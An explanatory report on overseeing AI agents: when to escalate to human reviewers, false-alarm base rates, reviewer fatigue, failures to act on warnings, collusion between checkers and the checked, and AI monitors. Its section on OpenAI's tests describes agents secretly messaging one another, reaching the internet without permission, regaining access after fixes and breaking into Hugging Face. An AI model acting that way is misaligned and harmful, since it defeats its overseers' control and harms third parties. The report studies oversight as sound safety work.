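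Reviewing a case is also a greater burden when the reviewer is busy, because each new case delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to a queue of experts. The model attaches a confidence level to each answer, for instance by answering several times and counting how often the answers agree. The best policy is to pass a question on when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the burden of the review plus the future burden of a longer queue.

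Suppose each waiting case costs $0.10 a minute, and the reviewer has an even chance of finishing a case in any given minute. If nothing else arrives, a new case adds $0.20 in waiting costs to an empty queue and $10 to a queue of 49. Including the $2 review, the total cost rises from $2.20 to $12. For the $50,000 command, the threshold rises from a chance of about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 580.

The system in this study gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple system may stop passing on such questions and never correct its overestimate of the model's reliability. Saketos and colleagues therefore designed theirs to treat the model as unreliable at each confidence level until enough reviews show otherwise. Its extra loss, compared with a system given the model's reliability from the start, grows at worst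 roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would about double it.

The method was tested on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Ignoring the queue made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it made results worse when they fell behind. The experts in the model always answer correctly, however long they have been working.

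### Why most alerts are false

Overseers of AI agents usually rely on an automated check to estimate the risk of each action. Dangerous actions are so rare that most alerts will be false, even from a good check.

Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A check catches 89% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's did in the experiment with planted commands, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 89 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,100 alerts would be real. The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

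| Harmless actions flagged | False alerts | All alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,088 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,089 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 189 | 47% | 3 hours |

People often confuse the share of harmless actions that a check flags with the share of its alerts that are false. In the top row, the first is 1% and the second is 99%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a percentage alone is not a policy, so developers should work out the expected number of cases for human review.

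Alerts can be worth reading even when most of them are false. In this example, a random action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, which was too low to justify a $2 review, but a flagged action has a chance of about 0.9%. At $50,000 of harm and a recognition rate of 0.14, reading the alert prevents about $62 of harm on average. If the harm were only $1,000, reading the alert would prevent about $1.20, which is less than the review costs, so the overseer would do better to ignore it.

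But sending the alert to a person may not be the best option. Allowing a flagged action costs $441 in expected harm. Sending it to the reviewer costs $381, because the reviewer misses most of the dangerous ones. Blocking it automatically costs about $99, nearly all of it in lost work. The reviewer would need to recognise at least 78% of dangerous actions to do better than an automatic block, even if they never refused a harmless one.

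Security teams have struggled with false alerts for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing formally that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare. The survey defines alert fatigue by three measurable signs: analysts leave too many alerts uninvestigated, label too many harmless ones as malicious, or become less accurate as a shift goes on. In severe cases, all three often occur together.

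### Alarms in hospitals and server rooms

Hospitals have some of the best counts of alarms. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

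Doctors also get on-screen warnings when they prescribe drugs. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 such alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate.

Override rates, like approval rates for permission prompts, are a poor measure of how well people judge alerts. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. The researchers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates might have removed both kinds of alert, or kept both.

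Filtering helps, but often leaves too many false alerts. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) reports that 74% to 99% of alerts on current remote patient monitoring platforms are false, and describes a filter that correctly dismissed 83.7% of false alerts in simulated cases. If 990 of 1,000 alerts were false and the filter kept all ten real ones, about 161 false alerts would remain, making up 94% of the alerts that reached staff.

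The numbers can be even larger in computing. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a gaming platform that produced about 300,000 alerts a day. Filtering removed 95% of them, leaving about ten a minute. A second step judges whether each minute's alerts need an engineer, with 98% accuracy. At 1,440 minutes a day, that means about 29 wrong judgements daily, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of these are faults that never reach an engineer.

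### When more review makes things worse

Most research on when an AI system should hand a case to a person, known as learning to defer, has assumed that the person's accuracy stays the same all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system counts how many cases the person has already handled and uses the count to decide whether the AI or the person gets the next one. The paper simulates a person who improves during a short warm-up, then tires slowly at first and faster later.

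The researchers tested the system on four sets of images. Averaged over every division of the work between person and machine, its accuracy was three percentage points higher than the best earlier method on one set and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on the others. Dividing the work did better than leaving it all to the person or the machine when the simulated person tired, but it had no clear advantage when the person stayed accurate throughout.

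They also ran a test with a fatigue curve based on real radiologists, whose recall (the share of abnormal scans they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. The simple escalation rule leaves out this effect of each review on later ones. At the radiologists' rate, each reading lowers recall by about 0.12 percentage points. If ten equally dangerous actions are still to come in a shift, one more review now means about 0.012 fewer catches later, on average. With recall at 70%, the extra review increases total catches only if the action has more than about a 1.7% chance of being dangerous. If only one dangerous action is still to come, that threshold falls to about 0.17%.

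In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies the idea to permission prompts for coding agents. An automated guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls the capacity. Each further review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 50% by the 50th review and 20% by the 65th.

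| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action is escalated. Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so about 35 get through instead of 47.

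Turan simulated the reviewers using an assumed pattern of fatigue, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The assumed decline is also much steeper than the radiologists', and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

The benefit of escalating less also depends on the guard, whose scores make it possible to leave out mostly harmless actions and keep the reviewer fresher for the others. Leaving out actions at random would let more of the dangerous ones through, because even a tired reviewer in this model catches 20% of them.

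Turan's guard flagged 26% of the harmless actions at one threshold and 88% at a stricter one, and it could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly everything. These rates are far above the 1% assumed earlier, but Turan had chosen hard cases, such as disguised commands and harmless ones that looked alarming. Reviewers might also disagree about these cases. When Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions from three points of view, it called 45 safe from the cautious one and 87 safe from the pragmatic one.

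In ordinary use, far fewer than two-thirds of an agent's actions are dangerous, so the 64% doesn't show how many a company should escalate. At that rate, a million actions would produce 640,000 requests. Anyone who wants a reviewer to approve something dangerous can also exploit fatigue by sending more cases than the reviewer can handle.

### Letting the AI agent decide when to ask

An AI agent may know more about the risk of an action than any outside check could reveal, so some researchers study when the agent should choose to ask a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which the agent and a person choose at the same time. The agent either acts on its own ("play") or asks, and the person either trusts the agent or oversees it.

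| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can change the action or shut the agent down |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, when an agent gains by acting instead of asking, its choice cannot make the person worse off.

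One condition is that each side's payoff must be the sum of a part that both share and a separate part that its own choices cannot change. Games with this structure are called potential games. The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call ask-burden, is that the person's separate part must not fall when the agent stops asking. A consultant who charged a fee for every review would violate this condition.

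Suppose the agent gains $10 by acting instead of asking. Its choice cannot change its own separate part, so the shared part must have risen by $10. The person gains the same $10, plus any change in the person's separate part. Under the ask-burden condition, that change cannot be negative.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same payoff, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then holds almost by definition, and the main difficulty is getting a real agent to have that payoff. Someone also has to specify which actions are unsafe.

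A weaker guarantee holds if the person's and the agent's payoffs are only similar. If they never differ by more than $50, the person is sure to benefit from the agent's independence only when the agent gains more than $100 from it.

Overman and Bayati tested the game on 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user's instructions were incomplete. They trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to play the agent and one to play the person. On tasks not used in training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The model playing the person oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. No human took part, and the model playing the person was far more attentive than the people in the experiments on permission prompts.

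Asking also helps only if the person takes the question as a sign of danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this. A safe retrieval gains 430 points on average and a hazardous one loses 840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the retrieval looks worth 49 points on average (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840).

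An operator who does not treat the robot's question as a warning will let the retrieval go ahead. Because asking has a downside and would change nothing, the robot does not ask, and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator stops the retrieval as soon as the robot asks. Without that understanding, the operator may have to learn from accidents.

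Tong suggests keeping such questions rare so that they stay informative. In this example, the operator should stop the robot only if the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. Suppose that 1% of retrievals are hazardous and the robot asks before every hazardous one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard when the robot asks is above 34% only if it also asks before fewer than about 2% of safe retrievals. If it asked more often than that, an operator with no other information would do better on average to let every retrieval go ahead, including the hazardous ones.

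## Why do warnings that were raised fail to stop harm?

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The chance of that is the last term in the formula for successful oversight, and it can be low even when capable people have seen the problem. Investigators have reconstructed three such cases in detail: Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

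### Six complaints about Madoff

In December 2008 Madoff confessed to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with money from new ones. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had not caught Madoff. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told the US Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The SEC received three versions of one complaint between 2000 and 2005, the last of which listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

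The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's advisory business. Its staff never took the step that Kotz's experts considered most critical, verifying his trades through an independent third party. In 1992 examiners looked at records kept by the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities on behalf of brokers, but they got them from Madoff.

Two SEC offices later examined Madoff at the same time. Neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. One team drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data but never sent it because, the team said, the data would take too long to review. Kotz's expert concluded that the data would have revealed the fraud. In the other examination, an assistant director asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff claimed to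 have cleared through it. The institution replied that the account had shown no activity in that period. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

The staff who investigated the most detailed complaint focused mainly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. They caught him in lies but accepted his explanations. They asked whether he held any options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps.

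Part of the problem was that the examiners didn't recognize Madoff's fraud. Their teams were relatively inexperienced and looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). But several people had evidence that contradicted Madoff's account, and one more letter or phone call might have exposed him.

The failed checks also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest.

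### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology and life sciences companies and invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. The bank's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which published a review of its own work that April. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

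Supervisors had been recording problems at the bank for years. In November 2021 they issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to raise cash when depositors want their money, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. Their first downgrade of any of the bank's ratings since 2017 came in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

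Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Earlier ratings also made it harder to act. When staff found the liquidity problems in November 2021, they questioned whether it was reasonable to change a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old.

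Slow escalation explains only part of the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that supervisors also missed some of the key issues that led to the bank's collapse. It found that supervision focused too much on whether the bank met oversight requirements and too little on the underlying risks. Faster action on the 31 findings would have helped only where they addressed the risks that brought the bank down.

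### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal software system, although they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several occasions when staff noticed part of this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
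| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test of hacking ability, whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents put the internal system out of action, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | |
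| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the agents and then to the break-in | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

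The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but eight days later, according to OpenAI, its existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Staff therefore repaired the system as they would after any security breach. The repairs wiped the message board but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around their limits. OpenAI had in effect stopped the tests for a day or two, but restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing.

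OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read agents' chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for and after tuning its monitors during the investigation to catch this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the security team's response on June 27.

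The account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI's two documents, published the same day, differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have".

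### Warnings that nobody put together

Several weak warnings can justify action when none of them would alone. Suppose 1% of firms are frauds, and a regulator receives three warnings about one firm, each five times as likely to arise at a fraud as at an honest firm. One warning raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 5%. All three raise it to 56%, if they are independent. If each warning goes to a different office, and each office acts only when the chance is above 20%, none will act.

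This describes much of what went wrong with Madoff. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that examiners communicated poorly with each other and did not properly log the start of their examinations in a tracking system that could have shown the overlap. The calculation slightly overstates what the SEC lost, because the complaints were not fully independent. Several relied on the same suspicious fact, that Madoff's returns were far too steady.

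At OpenAI, one group saw the message board in May, another saw it in June, and in July the leaders who decided what to do did not know how much it mattered. Each event also had a plausible explanation by itself. Unusual network activity is less surprising during a test of hacking ability, and busy software systems sometimes fail.

Poor information sharing does little to explain why warnings about Silicon Valley Bank failed. Supervisors there had most of the evidence in one place, and a briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board in February 2023 named the bank as an example of a large firm with significant safety and soundness risks. The supervisors already had the facts and were still gathering more, so better sharing would have done little to help them.

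### How much proof a stop requires

The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had felt they needed "ironclad assessments" of what had already gone wrong, which left less room for judgments about what could go wrong next. That standard of proof suits a court deciding whether to punish someone, but it is usually too high for deciding whether to pause or investigate.

As with escalation, the right standard depends on what is at stake. If pausing a test costs $100,000 and could prevent $10 million of damage, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%.

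The staff who examined Madoff applied an uneven standard of proof. They accepted his word as enough to settle a doubt in his favour, but did not check his story with other sources when he contradicted himself. One team also feared that it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested their clients' money with him. The standard that OpenAI's on-call staff applied on June 27 is less clear, because neither of the company's accounts gives their reasons for letting the test continue.

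Stopping also causes immediate problems for the person who decides to stop, while the harm from continuing usually comes later and falls on someone else. An SEC examiner who requested the trading data would have had to read it, while the losses from missing the fraud would fall on Madoff's clients. A bank supervisor who pushed for a downgrade in 2021 would have had to defend it to colleagues while the bank was growing fast. At OpenAI, stopping the test would have delayed its results, and much of the eventual damage was to another company.

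The cases support this explanation to different degrees. The SEC examiners said they didn't send the letter because of the time it would take, and Federal Reserve staff described the pressure on them. For OpenAI, the explanation is only a plausible guess, though the company's later precautions show that stopping can be expensive. OpenAI says its security work after the incident caused significant costs and delays to its research.

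### Who has to act

In all three cases it was unclear who had to act on a warning. The SEC had no formal procedure for handling tips. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the authority to change Silicon Valley Bank's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington. Those staff also had to approve any enforcement action against a bank of that size. OpenAI has since said it needs clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

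A rule can fail if the people applying it describe the problem as something else. From July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis. According to the Federal Reserve's review, this shortfall violated a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action. Supervisors and the bank instead called the shortfall "operational", and no such demand followed.

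Institutions can also fail to learn from their own reviews. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make the banks reduce them. A review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis had blamed delays on a culture of consensus. The 2023 review found both problems again.

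### The warnings that came to nothing

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that its authors knew in hindsight which facts proved most relevant and had less than seven weeks to do the work.

The choice of cases adds to the problem, because investigators write reports about warnings that came before disasters rather than similar warnings that came to nothing. Suppose a security team receives 200 alerts a year like OpenAI's on June 27, and one of them comes before a serious break-in. A report on the break-in will describe only that alert, which makes it look decisive. For the person on call that day, the chance that a serious break-in would follow was 1 in 200. At the costs in the earlier example, a sensible person would have let the test continue, because that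 chance is below 1%.

So it matters whether there is evidence from before the outcome was known, and in Madoff's case there is a lot. Kotz found that numerous private firms looked at the same red flags and decided that investing with him was unwise, even though they had no legal power to demand records. The missing step was also basic, and an examiner could have taken it without suspecting a huge fraud.

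Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, while similar banks had about ten each. Having some open findings was normal and did not mean that a bank was about to collapse. But 31 was unusual, and supervisors could have seen this at the time. In May 2022, ten months before the bank failed, supervisors' letters to it also described its risk management as ineffective. They had less reason to expect a run as fast as the one in March 2023, which the Federal Reserve called unprecedented.

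Hindsight bias is hardest to rule out in the OpenAI case. Responders on June 27 knew that agents were communicating through an improvised channel, which is a strong reason for concern. But OpenAI's accounts do not include the number of similar alerts its staff had handled that spring, or the number that turned out to be harmless. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the decision to continue was careless or a reasonable judgment that turned out badly.

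### Pausing by default

Deadlines are one way to stop warnings from being forgotten. After the Madoff case, the SEC inspector general's experts recommended that the agency assess every tip within 30 days and begin any resulting examination within 60, and the examination office agreed. A deadline makes someone look at the warning, but it does not determine what should happen if that person is still unsure.

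OpenAI's monitors page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

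OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a later system that makes pausing faster, in which a central tool can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitor sends the tool the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. There is a delay because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If the tool breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until the tool is working again.

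The human decision now takes most of the time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether to pause the agent. Even if everyone follows the rule, a pause could come about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough to limit the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling parts of several computer clusters. It would be too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in a few seconds.

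The rule might also have shortened the response on July 19. About five and a half hours passed after that day's first alert before responders began stopping the tests, and agents continued to extend their access to OpenAI's own systems during that time. It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on June 27. That day's alert was accurate, so responders could not have called it strictly false. But they had traced it to a hacking test, and someone in a hurry could take that as proof that nothing was wrong. The rule will work better if responders have to show that the activity was permitted, as well as where it came from.

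The main drawback of pausing work whenever staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false is that some pauses will be unnecessary. Suppose staff receive 200 severe alerts a year, show in time that 150 are false and pause work for the other 50. At $100,000 each, the pauses cost $5 million, so the rule is worth having if one of them prevents $10 million of damage. But if a less accurate monitor led to 500 pauses and still only one prevented any damage, the pauses would cost $50 million. In its August accounts, OpenAI did not report how many alerts have led to pauses or how many of those pauses were unnecessary, so outsiders can't yet make this calculation for the company.

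Frequent false stops would also change how people behave. Researchers who keep losing work will press for fewer kinds of alert to count as severe, and responders facing a 30-minute deadline may dismiss alerts as false too readily. A company could check for this by having someone outside the team review a sample of dismissed alerts. Keeping a record of dismissed alerts would also provide the missing evidence about warnings that came to nothing.

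Pausing by default suits AI tests better than banks. After a false alarm, a company can usually restart a test and lose only some time and computing power. If a regulator publicly restricts a healthy bank, frightened depositors may start the run the regulator wanted to prevent. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that more forceful oversight can add to banks' burdens and make it harder for them to provide finance.

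When stopping everything would do too much damage, the default response to a warning can be a smaller step. The experts who reviewed the Madoff examinations recommended that SEC examiners always verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. This check would do little harm to an honest firm, and examiners could run it without first deciding whether they believed the complaint.

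## Can the checking be handed to auditors or to other AI systems?

An overseer who is short of time can delegate the checking, for example to an auditor or an AI monitor. This makes more time available for checking, but the overseer then has to find out whether the checker did the work and reported the results truthfully. Delegation works best when the party being checked has no power over the checker and somebody regularly tests the checker's work.

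### When the checker and the overseen party cooperate

Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analyses a principal who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. In one example, an engineer examines a sample of the worker's parts and reports to the factory owner how many are faulty. The owner sees only the report.

If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, this is easy to manage. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner pays the worker less when the engineer reports faults.

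The arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose a bad report reduces the worker's pay by $100. The worker would pay up to $100 for a good report, and an engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by writing one, so any payment under $100 leaves both better off. In Tirole's example, the owner then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire an engineer.

The owner could outbid the worker by paying the engineer a little over $100 for each report of a fault. But the engineer would then have a reason to invent faults, so the owner would also have to demand proof, such as the faulty part. Or the owner could tie the engineer's pay to later evidence, such as customers returning parts.

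Tirole expected people who collude to trade favours more often than money. He cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a public accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. People return favours more reliably when they expect to keep dealing with each other, so Tirole argued that long relationships make collusion easier. He saw this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and civil servants who move between posts.

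A checker can also help the overseen party by not checking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes agreements to misreport the checker's findings from agreements to stop checking. A principal may discover a false report by re-examining the checker's evidence, but this doesn't work if the checker never gathered any.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

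Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested a different system with 473 plants.

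The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had presumably not taken them all.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

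- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

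Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

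Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. An honest report could have serious consequences, because the regulator punished the dirtiest plants most severely and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of all the plants in the year before the experiment.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new one. This suggests that the false readings under the old system came more from its incentives than from the auditors' lack of skill.

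Repeating a fifth of the readings is enough to expose habitual lying. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of lying. The researchers therefore averaged the differences across pollutants when they set auditors' pay.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Repeat readings would help less if plants could still hire lenient auditors, and without repeat readings, plants could use side payments to undo the effect of a fixed fee.

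The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements. The engineers had little reason to please these plants, because their colleges were not eligible to audit the plants. The researchers had raised the central fund for the study, so a permanent system would need a permanent source of money.

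### Boeing's own staff as the regulator's checkers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying that new aircraft are safe. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from a sensor led a flight control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In a 2020 report, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within about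 four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and did not send the FAA certification documents explaining the change. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

This case can be explained without a bribe, because an employee who delays a new aircraft annoys the people who decide on promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the respondents who did the FAA's work said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing chose and paid the people who did the checking, whereas the Gujarat reforms took both powers away from the party being checked.

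The FAA used this arrangement because it has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Commercial flying in the United States also became much safer over decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

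### Planting violations to test the checker

A checker who expects to find nothing has little reason to look. David Rahman's 2012 economics paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* proposes that whoever employs the monitor should sometimes create a violation on purpose, for example by secretly asking a worker to shirk, and reward the monitor for reporting it. Duflo and colleagues note that repeat readings served a similar purpose in Gujarat, where pollution varies randomly without anyone deliberately changing it.

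Suppose a monitor has 100 cases to check, and the principal has planted violations in two of them. Each check takes $1 of effort. The monitor earns $100 for each planted violation it reports and loses $3 for each false alarm. If the other 98 cases are harmless, the monitor has the following choices.

| What the monitor does | Rewards | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every case and recognises both violations | $200 | $100 of effort | $100 gain |
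| Reports every case without looking | $200 | $294 for false alarms | $94 loss |
| Reports nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Planting violations makes careful checking the monitor's best choice, even though nobody has really broken a rule. This helps when successful deterrence would otherwise leave inspectors with nothing to find. The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor which violations are planted.

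Airports use a version of this idea. Software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. The added targets should help with screeners' tendency to miss rare ones, and the results let managers estimate how often screeners recognize a threat.

The estimate applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons and explosives past airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. Those testers carried physical objects through the whole checkpoint, so they also tested the body searches, which inserted pictures cannot do. Planted tests of AI monitors have the same limitation, although a company can run thousands of them at little expense.

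### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

An AI monitor can solve much of the coverage problem. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the agent's chain of thought, its actions and their results, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It classifies anything suspicious by type and severity, and people investigate the serious cases.

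By March 2026 the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic was outside it. About 1,000 conversations caused moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system, and no real conversation caused an alert at the highest level. If the total was 20 million sessions, people had to look at about 1 in 20,000. Reading 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which is manageable over five months.

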